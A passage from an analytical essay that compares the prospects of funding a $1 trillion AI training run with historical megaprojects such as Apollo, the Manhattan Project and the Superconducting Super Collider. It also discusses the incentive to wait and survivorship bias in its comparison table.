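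Drug development is the only case in the table that continued without a definite prediction, and it had strong revenue and small individual bets. A lab that wanted a $1 trillion run after a plateau would have neither. It would need some combination of a frightened government and many patient backers. But the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the two cases motivated mainly by fear, both had a clear goal from the start.

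### Where training runs differ

A lab can use its chips for other work, whereas Congress could do little with the partly dug tunnel for the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. This makes a $1 trillion computing system easier to fund than these cases suggest, but it doesn't make a single $1 trillion training run easier to fund.

Waiting is also more attractive for an AI lab than for particle physicists, because the cost of a given training result keeps falling. The Higgs boson's mass is fixed, so physicists need much the same collision energy to produce it in any year. The fibre companies were in a similar position to the labs, since better equipment made their new cables unnecessary.

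AI training can also be scaled up in smaller steps than a collider or a Moon landing. A collider can't find anything with half its ring, and a rocket that gets only halfway to the Moon can't land anyone there, so the backers of those projects had to approve most of the cost before they got any of the result. But a lab trying to reach $1 trillion this way would have to persuade its backers again after each disappointing run.

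Five of the eight projects in the table went ahead, but we can't infer from this whether the chance of a $1 trillion run is 60% or 1%. People remember large successes and failures, and they forget most of the proposals that never got past a committee. Mars is in the table only because it came after Apollo. A longer list would probably contain many more rejections like it, though how many depends on what counts as a serious proposal.
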